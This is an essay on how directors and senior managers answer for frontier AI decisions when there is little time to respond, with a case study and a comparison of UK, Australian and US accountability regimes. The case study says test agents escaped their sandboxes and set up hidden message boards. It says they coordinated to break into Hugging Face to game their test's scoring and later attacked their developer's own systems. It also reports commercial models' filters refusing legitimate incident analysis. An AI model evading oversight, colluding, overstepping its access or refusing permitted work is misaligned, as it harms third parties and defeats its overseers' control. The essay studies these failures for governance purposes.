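# Executive responsibility for frontier AI decisions when there is little time to respond

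## Frontier AI decisions and what it means to answer for them

Executive responsibility for frontier AI concerns the directors and senior managers who decide how a company builds or uses the most capable AI models and who have to answer for those decisions. Company lawyers and financial regulators have long argued over what a firm's leaders must know and do about serious risks. Researchers in AI governance ask who should control models that can write software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These questions have come together because such models now act, and help attackers to act, faster than a board can convene.

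### Frontier AI, developers and user firms

An AI model is software that a company trains on large amounts of data, and an AI system is a model together with the programs around it. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), which sixteen organisations agreed to at a summit in Seoul, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. As the field advances, one year's best model soon stops meeting this definition. Legislators want a test that a company can apply before it starts training, so California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) uses the amount of computing. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). Computing is only a proxy for capability, and the law requires a state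 department to advise every year on whether to change the definition. The definition in the *Commitments* is more useful for questions of responsibility, because directors face the risks of the best current models whether or not a given model exceeds a computing threshold.

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains frontier models. A user firm is an organisation that uses frontier AI, or is exposed to other people's use of it, without training it. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a "provider" develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. "User firm" is broader than "deployer" because it includes organisations such as a bank that has never bought an AI product but still has to defend itself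 against attackers who use one. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warned company boards that frontier models can find weaknesses in software and quickly turn them into attacks, combine several minor flaws into a serious breach, and do this with little or no human oversight.

Developers also use their own models, often long before customers can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ considerably from the public one. It may lack the training and filters that make a public model refuse harmful requests, and companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. It may also read the company's private code, start training runs and use other AI systems,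 and employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. Internal deployment can last for months or become permanent. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Kwon and Casper distinguish internal deployment from development, the stage before an AI system is operational. For deciding who answers for harm, this distinction starts internal deployment too late, because a model under test can already do damage if it can run code and reach a network. Tests that give a model tools should therefore also count as internal deployment.

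Rules for using AI systems inside the companies that build them are recent and patchy. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to be used internally first, and wrote that governance of such use appeared absent. California's law followed five months later. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but it also requires large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that the law does not define "extensively". Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment.

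### The decisions at issue

A developer faces seven decisions about a frontier model, and each can come up more than once in the model's life.

- Whether to continue training. The Seoul commitments include a pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below thresholds that the company has set in advance, so stopping is supposed to be a real option.
- Whether to test with safeguards switched off. Testers do this to learn what the model could do in the worst case, and for the length of the test the model really can do it.
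- Whether to deploy the model internally, to which staff, and with which permissions.
- Whether to release it to customers or the public. This is the decision that outsiders notice, and in California the developer must publish a report on the model no later than the release.
- Whether to restrict it, by narrowing the group of users or turning off some functions.
- Whether to withdraw it. This works while the model runs on the developer's own servers; a developer that has published the model itself cannot call the copies back.
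- What to disclose, and to whom. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A user firm has fewer decisions to make, but they are no less serious. It decides whether to adopt a model, whether to connect it to critical systems such as payments or customer records, whether to depend on one supplier, and when to disconnect. Dependence tends to build up through many small purchases, and it determines whether the firm can disconnect at all. In June 2026 the United States government restricted access to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class of models, according to the iTnews article *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*. A firm that has built an essential service on a single model has no say in such an order. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority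 (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, therefore expects firms to have credible ways to leave or replace a supplier, according to the law firm Ashurst.

### Boards, committees and managers

A board of directors sets a company's aims and the amount of risk it will accept, appoints the chief executive and oversees the company's performance. It meets a limited number of times a year, and most of its members usually have other jobs. A board committee is a smaller group of directors that studies one subject, such as audit or risk, in more detail and reports to the full board. The chief executive runs the company using the powers the board delegates, and settles disputes between departments. Senior managers each run an area, such as security or research, and make or delegate its daily decisions. In banking and insurance, some countries' laws also make named managers answerable for their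 areas.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises boards to "oversee and challenge" management on how the company carries out its defences. The law firm Corrs reports in *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* that APRA expects directors to understand AI well enough to set direction and dispute what managers tell them, and worries that boards rely on suppliers' material without examining the risks themselves.

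Practice seems to lag some way behind. Walker and Fallon Smith, in the accountancy body ACCA's magazine, cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which 72% of top executives said their companies had scaled up AI, but only a third had governance protocols in place. They also cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 75% of British financial firms used AI and 46% only partly understood the systems they had. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI and rely on firms' own accounts, so they are a loose guide to frontier AI. If anything, firms are likely to understand frontier models less well, because these models are newer and can do more.

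A board ordinarily approves a policy and a budget but decides none of the particulars. A manager turns the policy and budget into permissions, and an engineer acts on them. When the result is bad, people call all of them "responsible", but in different senses.

### Five notions and one invented case

Suppose that one evening an engineer at an AI company starts an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor and a network connection. Her manager approved the agent a month earlier, and one of the company's directors approved the budget that paid for it. During the night the agent gets into another company's system and damages it.

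| Notion | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | Without this act the damage would not have happened | True of the engineer, the manager and the director, and of what the agent did |
| Having the task | The work was this person's job | The engineer had to run the agent; perhaps nobody had the job of watching it overnight |
| Having the authority | A recognised power to approve, refuse, delay or stop something, also called a decision right | The manager could refuse the tool and the director the budget; whether the engineer may stop a run without asking depends on the company's rules |
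| Being accountable | A duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | The engineer answers to her manager, the manager to his superiors, the director to the board and the shareholders |
| Being legally liable | A court or authority can order payment or a penalty under a law | Probably the company first; the individuals only if the law and their own conduct allow it |

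Causation does little to establish who should answer for the damage. Four things had to happen for it to occur, and identifying the most immediate one, the agent's own activity, doesn't help, because no court or employer can fine or dismiss an agent.

Task and authority look alike on an organisation chart, but the person doing a task may not have the authority to stop it. An engineer who sees strange network traffic at three in the morning may be able to end the run but lack permission to abandon an expensive test, while the manager who has that permission is asleep. The company then has both the knowledge and the authority it needs, but in two different people.

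Accountability needs a narrower definition here than in everyday speech, where people use the word for almost any virtue in an organisation. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition applies fairly well to companies if boards, shareholders and regulators take the place of parliaments.

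The definition excludes some things that companies call accountability. A blog post about the incident does not count, because its readers cannot compel an answer or impose a penalty. Bovens argues more generally that a forum needs information, but that publishing it does not by itself hold anyone to account. Someone can be held accountable without being punished, as long as consequences are possible. These may be informal, such as a ruined reputation.

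Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Orders, budgets and rules direct conduct beforehand, whereas an account comes afterwards. The two influence each other, because people who expect questions adjust what they do. A manager who knows that a regulator may later ask why he approved the tool has a reason to limit its network access now. This effect depends on a forum hearing of the matter. Customers, researchers and journalists notice faults in released models, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no such signals. A developer can therefore take its riskiest decisions at the stage when the fewest outsiders are able to ask about them.

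A forum that does hear of the damage still has to decide whom to hold to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to handle it. The forum can hold the company itself to account, so a court doesn't have to find out who did what. It can hold the chief executive to account for everyone and leave her to deal with her subordinates later. It can treat every member of the organisation as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is unfair except in small bodies that decide together; a board of directors may be one. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, so that the engineer answers for the settings she chose, the manager for approving the tool without limits, and the director for paying for agents without asking who would watch them. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. It also requires the most evidence, because someone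 has to reconstruct what each person knew and decided at the time.

Shabad (2026) sets a stricter condition in *The three-year test*, an opinion piece for the business school IMD. A person can answer for a decision only if they were its author, meaning that they understood the context, weighed the alternatives and were free to choose differently. By this standard, a chief executive who had never heard of the agent could describe the damage but not answer for it. Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because ministers and chief executives routinely answer for their subordinates. It is more convincing when applied to the rules on who may start an agent and with what permissions. The chief executive set those rules, or failed to set them, and can fairly be made to answer for that.

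Shabad cites the case of Danske Bank, which came under investigation by several authorities at once in 2018. By his account, the Danish regulator found that the bank had documented its decision-making so poorly that its directors and executives could not answer several questions. Shabad concludes that an audit trail cannot replace people who understood the decision. The finding supports at least as well the simpler conclusion that, without records, even people who took part in a decision may be able to say little about it.

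Walker and Fallon Smith warn that if several people claim shared accountability, "nobody is actually accountable". This warning is compatible with judging each person by their own part, as long as the parts are distinct. The engineer, the manager and the director can each answer for a different decision. Problems arise when all three claim the same decision, or when none of them is responsible for a decision such as whether to monitor the agent overnight.

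Legal liability has its own rules. A company may owe compensation even if its staff did nothing a reasonable colleague would criticise, and a chief executive may lose her job over an incident for which no court could fine her. Bovens notes that most Western countries accept that an organisation can itself be liable under civil, administrative and even criminal law. The owner of the damaged system will probably sue the company because it has more money than the engineer. The lawsuit may compensate the owner without establishing which of the three decisions was the bad one.

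### Deliberation and speed

Good answers to a forum take time to prepare, and most of the preparation has to happen before the decision. Somebody must collect the facts, hear objections, compare the alternatives and write down the reasons. A fast incident leaves no time for this. The Australian Signals Directorate expects frontier AI to cut the time attackers need to find and exploit a weakness from days to hours. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that financial firms told Australian regulators they may have little opportunity to refer a decision to someone more senior during an incident.

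The engineer at three in the morning is caught between the two demands. If she calls her manager, who then calls the chief executive, the company will have a respectable record of its deliberations, but the other company's system will be wrecked. If she ends the run at once, she may prevent the damage, but she will have decided alone, on partial information, and people with weeks to study the logs will judge her afterwards. If the traffic turns out to have been harmless, she will also have to explain the lost test. An employee who expects to be blamed for stopping but not for waiting will tend to wait.

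Automation eases the problem of speed but makes it harder to hold someone answerable. A program could cut the agent's network connection within a second of the first odd request, without anyone making a decision at that moment. Shabad fears that organisations which hand decisions to machines will keep people who are answerable in name only. Part of the reply is that whoever chose the condition for cutting the connection can answer for that choice if they understood it. Human supervision also has limits. Walker and Fallon Smith want boards to ask how many decisions an AI system makes in a day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are more than the reviewers can handle.

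For any decision about a frontier model, a company has to settle in advance who will answer for the decision, who may act immediately without asking anyone, and who knows enough about the model to do either.

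## How much time there is to respond to an incident

An engineer who sees unusual traffic at three in the morning has time to wake her manager if the damage is a day away, but not if it is ten minutes away. A company can estimate in advance how long she is likely to have and how much of that time will pass before anyone acts.

### The response window

The response window is the time between the first detectable sign of an incident and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. It opens when the sign appears, whether or not anyone notices it. A company that notices an intrusion nine hours after the first detectable sign has already lost nine hours of its window. Better monitoring lengthens the window by making earlier signs detectable.

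Five things have to happen before the window closes.

- Detecting: a person or a program notices the sign.
- Attributing: someone works out what is causing it, and whether the source is the company's own model, a customer or an outside attacker.
- Escalating: the news reaches somebody with the authority to act.
- Deciding: that person or body chooses what to do.
- Containing: staff or software carry out the choice and it takes effect.

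A human decision can prevent the harm only if the five together take less time than the window:

*detecting + attributing + escalating + deciding + containing < response window*

Suppose attackers get into a payments company's network at 8 p.m. on a Friday and will finish copying the customer database 12 hours later. The monitoring system raises an alarm after one hour. An analyst then needs two hours to establish that the traffic is an intrusion and half an hour to reach somebody senior, and the network team needs half an hour to cut the connection. These steps take four hours, which leaves eight for the decision. If the decision belongs to a committee that needs a day to convene, the response takes 28 hours, and the attackers finish 16 hours before the connection is cut.

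The committee's 24 hours alone exceed the window, so faster monitoring would not be enough. If a duty manager decided in 15 minutes instead, the total would fall to four and a quarter hours. If the attackers needed only three hours, the duty manager would also be too late, and the company would have to speed up its analysis or let a program cut the connection. But if the company had noticed someone trying a stolen password on the database a week earlier, even the committee would have had time to meet.

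The sum can overstate the delay, because a company can sometimes act before it knows who is attacking it, for example by disconnecting a server. Harm also seldom has a single point of no return. A company can replace a stolen password but cannot get back a copied file, so the time to respond depends on the kind of harm. The legal deadline for reporting to an authority is separate and may expire long after the harm is done.

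### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provides real times for these parts. In July, AI agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to study what the agents did. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for what its staff knew and decided, but METR's analysis of the agents'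 messages and transcripts supports much of the account of the attack.

The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to isolate a program from other systems. OpenAI had cut many of the sandboxes off from the internet and intended most agents to work alone, but the agents could still reach one shared internal server that supplied software packages.

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. OpenAI does not report that any of its staff had noticed by this point, and nobody could decide how to respond until someone did.

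By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Detection had taken about two weeks. OpenAI does not say whether this team could stop the training or told anyone who could, and it does not mention a halt. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that training began on 11 June for a new "highly persistent" model with access to the same server. This model was apparently behind most of the later attack. Its training began more than two weeks after the internal team's observations, so whoever approved it could have taken them into account, if they had heard of them.

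On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that stopping the run was not required, and it continued. Agents had obtained administrator rights over the server the evening before the alert and kept them for more than a week.

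OpenAI does not name the person who received this advice or who could have overruled it. Its remedies since the incident include clarifying who makes decisions when models misbehave, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

The advice is more understandable than it seems in hindsight. A test that asks models to attack software will produce traffic that resembles an attack, and OpenAI deliberately turns off some safeguards for such tests. A responder could therefore have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. The message board should have counted as evidence against that interpretation, because the test gave each agent its own task and no permission to talk to the others. But a responder needed to know how the researchers had designed the test, as well as how to read network alerts, to recognize this.

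Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and crashed it. An alert followed on 5 July, the Sunday of a holiday weekend in the United States. That day, responders found an administrator-level break-in, opened a security incident and took the server offline. The server repair was quick, and by the end of 6 July they had revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a rebuilt server online. They also told the software's maker about the flaw.

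According to OpenAI, the leaders who decided how to respond in July did not know about the message board or see the significance of agents communicating with one another. A team had seen the board in late May, and on-call responders had identified it on 27 June, but the information did not reach those leaders. They removed a security flaw, which erased the messages, but did not ask what agents that organise themselves would do on a new server.

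On 7 July OpenAI approved a restart of the cyber tests. Neither OpenAI nor METR says who approved it. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and OpenAI's logs show agents back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

### The attack of 11 to 13 July

The restarted tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. Some of them built a new message board on 8 July, and METR counts roughly 1,200 agents that found it. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat.

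Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which had the agents' written reasoning, concludes that they mainly wanted information about how the test was scored.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the agents' message board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned confidential data, including credentials for its production systems. These were on the message board by 05:04. Agents soon used the same method to download private datasets. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Early on Monday 13 July they copied private source code.

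OpenAI's staff could presumably have stopped the tests at any time during these days, since they did so a week later, but OpenAI reports no alert that would have prompted them to. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same time. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended the runs. It has no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the attack. The harm might have been greater if those runs had continued.

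Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected it "earlier this week" with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. By then the agents had had most or all of the weekend to operate. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that in July it did not.

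### Finding out whose agents they were

Identifying the model responsible took longer than the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. The analysis established what the intruder had done, but Hugging Face still did not know which model was responsible when it published its disclosure on 16 July.

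On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At that point, people at OpenAI did not know that their own tests had caused the attack on Hugging Face.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around OpenAI's package server, where agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and gained control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI had no indication yet of a link with Hugging Face, but to act it only needed to know that the activity came from a test it could switch off.

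Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. On 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and that OpenAI's server appeared in its evidence. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

Executive leadership first appears in OpenAI's account at this stage, receiving regular reports from the teams handling the response. The decisions also became larger. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down what it believed were all uses of the family of models involved, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version that was still in use. It also paused other training. OpenAI had ended a test run in an afternoon, but it needed another ten days to find every copy of the model.

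### Two windows in one incident

The times below come from OpenAI's log, and the intervals are simple subtraction.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and internet access, about 26 May | Confidential data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | about 46 days |
| On-call staff advise that stopping is not required, 27 June | The same | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, 5 July, 19:50 | The same | 5 days 9 hours |
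| Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | The same | 3 days 5 hours |
| Confidential data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | Production credentials reach the message board, 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| The same | First command on a Hugging Face server, 16:07 | 11½ hours |
| The same | Agents copy source code, 13 July, 00:50 | 44 hours |
| The same | OpenAI's first alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
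| OpenAI's first alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5½ hours |

OpenAI had more than six weeks to respond, counting from the team's observation in late May. A committee that needs a day to convene could have met many times in that period, and a board that meets every two months had a fair chance of holding a regular meeting. Detection was slow at first, but attribution on 27 June took no more than a day and containment on 5 July took hours. The weak parts of the response were escalation and decision-making, which depend more on people and rules than on the speed of machines.

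Once the tests restarted, the weak part was detection. A duty officer with full power to stop any test would have had nothing to act on between 8 and 19 July. OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim. If the claim is right, an on-call responder would have had ample time to act, but a committee that takes a day to convene would have had almost no time left for detecting, attributing and containing the incident.

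The table shows that how quickly Hugging Face had to respond depended on which loss it was trying to prevent. No duty officer could be expected to work out what was happening and cancel the credentials within 26 minutes on a Saturday morning. But the source code was safe for 44 hours after the first data left, so even a slow committee could have met in time to protect it if Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion at once.

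### Attacks on user firms

Only OpenAI had access to the six weeks of warnings. Hugging Face could see what happened on its own systems, where the early activity with exposed credentials would have looked much like a customer's. User firms are usually in this position because an attacker prepares elsewhere. By the time the firm can detect anything, only the short window for responding is left.

The Australian Signals Directorate forecasts that frontier AI will shrink attackers' preparation from days to hours, and the Hugging Face attack provides measurements from a single case. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is about 160 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. This average covers hundreds of agents,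 includes preparation on other companies' systems, and gives little indication of how many actions helped the attack. A criminal with less computing power than OpenAI would probably manage fewer. Still, a security team that works office hours would have been absent for most of that period.

Two months earlier, on 15 May 2026, HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had issued a joint statement on what frontier AI means for financial firms' cyber defences. According to the statement, current models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, and work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. The three bodies want firms to find and repair weaknesses more quickly and more often, with automation where appropriate, and to consider automated defences that work at a speed comparable to that of the attacks. They also ask firms to be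 able to contain an attack and recover from it quickly, and to manage the same risks in their suppliers' software.

The statement says firms should limit the operational risks of faster repairs, since a badly tested software update can stop a bank's payments as effectively as an attacker can. Boards and senior managers should understand frontier AI risks well enough to set direction and oversee the staff who manage them. Spending should reflect the threat, including the extra exposure from old systems that suppliers no longer support.

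Of the five parts, the statement covers detecting and containing fairly well and leaves deciding mostly to the firms. The three bodies do not give a number of hours or say who should be able to disconnect a critical system on a Saturday. They also say they are not introducing new expectations, but Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, reads the statement as a signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its existing rules on governance and resilience. To know whether it is fast enough, a bank has to work out how long it has to respond for each system and compare that with the time its staff need in practice.

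A firm that plans to use AI to investigate an attack may find that its usual supplier's model refuses to help, as Hugging Face did when analysing its logs. Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves, before an incident occurs. That would shorten attribution with little loss of supervision, unlike handing the decision itself to a program.

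### Whether people are now too slow

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". It describes how one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. No company's escalation procedure is likely to work that fast. On 19 July OpenAI had a working alert, but its agents still made progress for hours while people investigated.

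Other readers of OpenAI's technical report pointed to the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, makes a similar point in its title. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

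The dates support the critics on the main point, because people had time to make most of the decisions that mattered. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had weeks to tell someone. The responders on 27 June had identified the cause and could have recommended a stop. These were failures of ordinary management, and faster software would not have fixed them unless somebody had first decided what the software should treat as a reason to stop. However, no person could have kept the first credentials from spreading, and only an automatic control is fast enough to prevent that kind of harm.

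This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, the agents were conspicuous. They crashed a server and left tens of thousands of messages on a machine that OpenAI controlled. They were trying to pass a test and, as far as METR could tell, were not trying to stay hidden from human investigators. OpenAI expects deliberate attackers to use similar groups of agents with more sophistication, and those attackers may give much less warning. Second, investigators looked for warnings after they knew the outcome. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders saw in those months that led to nothing, so it is hard to say how often stopping at every such alert would have halted harmless research.

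That uncertainty matters more for 27 June than for 7 July. In June a responder had to judge an ambiguous alert during a weekend. By 7 July the company knew that its agents had taken over a server, the tests were already suspended, and no attack on an outsider was under way. Waiting another week would have delayed some research. Whoever approved the restart had time to ask what the agents had been doing on the server, and two groups of colleagues could have told them.

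## Making one senior manager answerable

OpenAI has not published the name of whoever restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. A large British bank has to tell its supervisors in advance which executive runs its technology, so it would struggle to keep the equivalent name from them. This requirement goes back to the banking crisis of 2008. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or by saying that decisions had been made collectively. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, to insurers since 2018 and to most other financial firms since 2019.

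### From approval to sanction

Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

Suppose a bank wants to appoint a new head of operations and technology. She cannot take the post until the regulators approve her as fit and proper, meaning honest, competent and financially sound. The bank's application must include a statement of responsibilities listing the areas she will manage, and the bank must file a new one if her duties change significantly. The regulators also keep a list of prescribed responsibilities, and the bank must assign each one to a senior manager.

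The bank then writes a responsibilities map, a single document showing who reports to whom and how the individual statements fit together. A supervisor can use the map to spot areas that nobody manages or that several people claim. Smaller firms outside banking and insurance do not need a map.

Once she is in post, conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. They allow her to delegate, provided that she chooses a suitable person and oversees the work.

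She also has a statutory duty of responsibility. To punish her under it, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible for managing the relevant activity at the time, and that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. The 2013 legislation would have made her prove that she had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden to the regulators in 2016, before they had ever used the original version. The change matters less in practice than one might expect, because a manager with no record of what she asked and what people told her has little evidence to counter the regulator's account.

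Under the FCA's guidance, whether a senior manager took reasonable steps depends on what a competent manager would have done in the same position at the time, given what she knew or ought to have known. A bad outcome alone therefore does not show that she failed to take reasonable steps, and ignorance is not automatically a defence.

The regulators can fine her without an upper limit, censure her publicly, restrict or suspend her approval, or ban her from the industry. The bank may not pay the fine for her. She also commits a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if she knowingly takes a risk that causes a bank to fail and her conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators began consulting on a lighter regime in which fewer posts would need advance approval.

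### Australia and the United States

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. APRA runs it with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets. Firms register their directors and senior executives as "accountable persons", but no regulator has to judge them suitable first. Larger firms also file accountability statements and an accountability map. Accountable persons must act with honesty, care and diligence. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent serious damage to the firm's soundness and material breaches of certain financial laws.

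The main difference is in the sanctions. Australian executives who fail in these obligations cannot be fined for that failure alone, because Parliament left such fines out of the Act. A court can fine them only if they were involved in their firm's own breach, for example by helping it happen. But a regulator can disqualify them, and their firm must cut their variable pay in proportion to the failure. To make these cuts possible, firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years.

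The United States took a narrower approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify with each quarterly and annual report that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements risks up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the certification is wilful.

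It is hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged under these provisions, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. The Act also lets the securities regulator reclaim an executive's bonus after misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, and courts have allowed this even when someone else committed the misconduct.

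| | United Kingdom | Australia | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Senior managers whom regulators have approved | Directors and executives whom the firm has registered | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
| What they answer for | Their area of the business | Their area of the business | The truth of a report and the state of the controls behind it |
| What an authority must show | No reasonable steps, usually together with a breach by the firm | A failure to meet the person's obligations, such as taking reasonable steps | For a crime, that the officer knew the report fell short |
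| Consequences for the person | Fine, censure, suspension, ban; prison in one extreme case | Loss of variable pay, disqualification; a fine only for involvement in the firm's breach | Fine, prison, repayment of bonuses |

Certification works best for something that won't change before it can be checked, such as last quarter's accounts. A developer could change a model's permissions the day after an executive certified them. The chief executives of American brokers certify their controls on automated trading every year, but this doesn't establish who should stop a system at short notice. The British and Australian regimes come closer to establishing this because they make a senior manager continuously responsible for an area, whatever happens in it.

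### Who answers for AI today

Neither regime has a prescribed responsibility for AI. In a British bank, responsibility for a frontier model falls to whoever manages the area where the bank uses it, and usually also to the heads of technology and risk. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA asked firms whether it should create a separate AI responsibility, add AI to the statements of existing senior managers, or explain how reasonable steps apply. In an Australian bank, the executive responsible for information technology is the most obvious candidate, alongside the executives in charge of risk and the products concerned.

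The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, thought this too vague. In January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover consumer protection and senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI, including the level of assurance expected of them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard had also noted that firms had only general guidance and enforcement cases from before the spread of AI, though it thought the old cases supplied part of the answer.

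Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England rejected the Treasury Committee's description of its approach as "wait and see". The FCA promised in March to share examples of good and poor practice, and published them on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication includes 20 case studies and a part on senior managers and reasonable steps. The FCA stresses that the examples create no new requirements.

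The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in the areas they run and responsible for its risks from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need not be technical experts, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge the people who are. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had introduced AI tools before working out how to govern them, and that when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or to dispute decisions.

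On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns AI that can take actions such as moving money. A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

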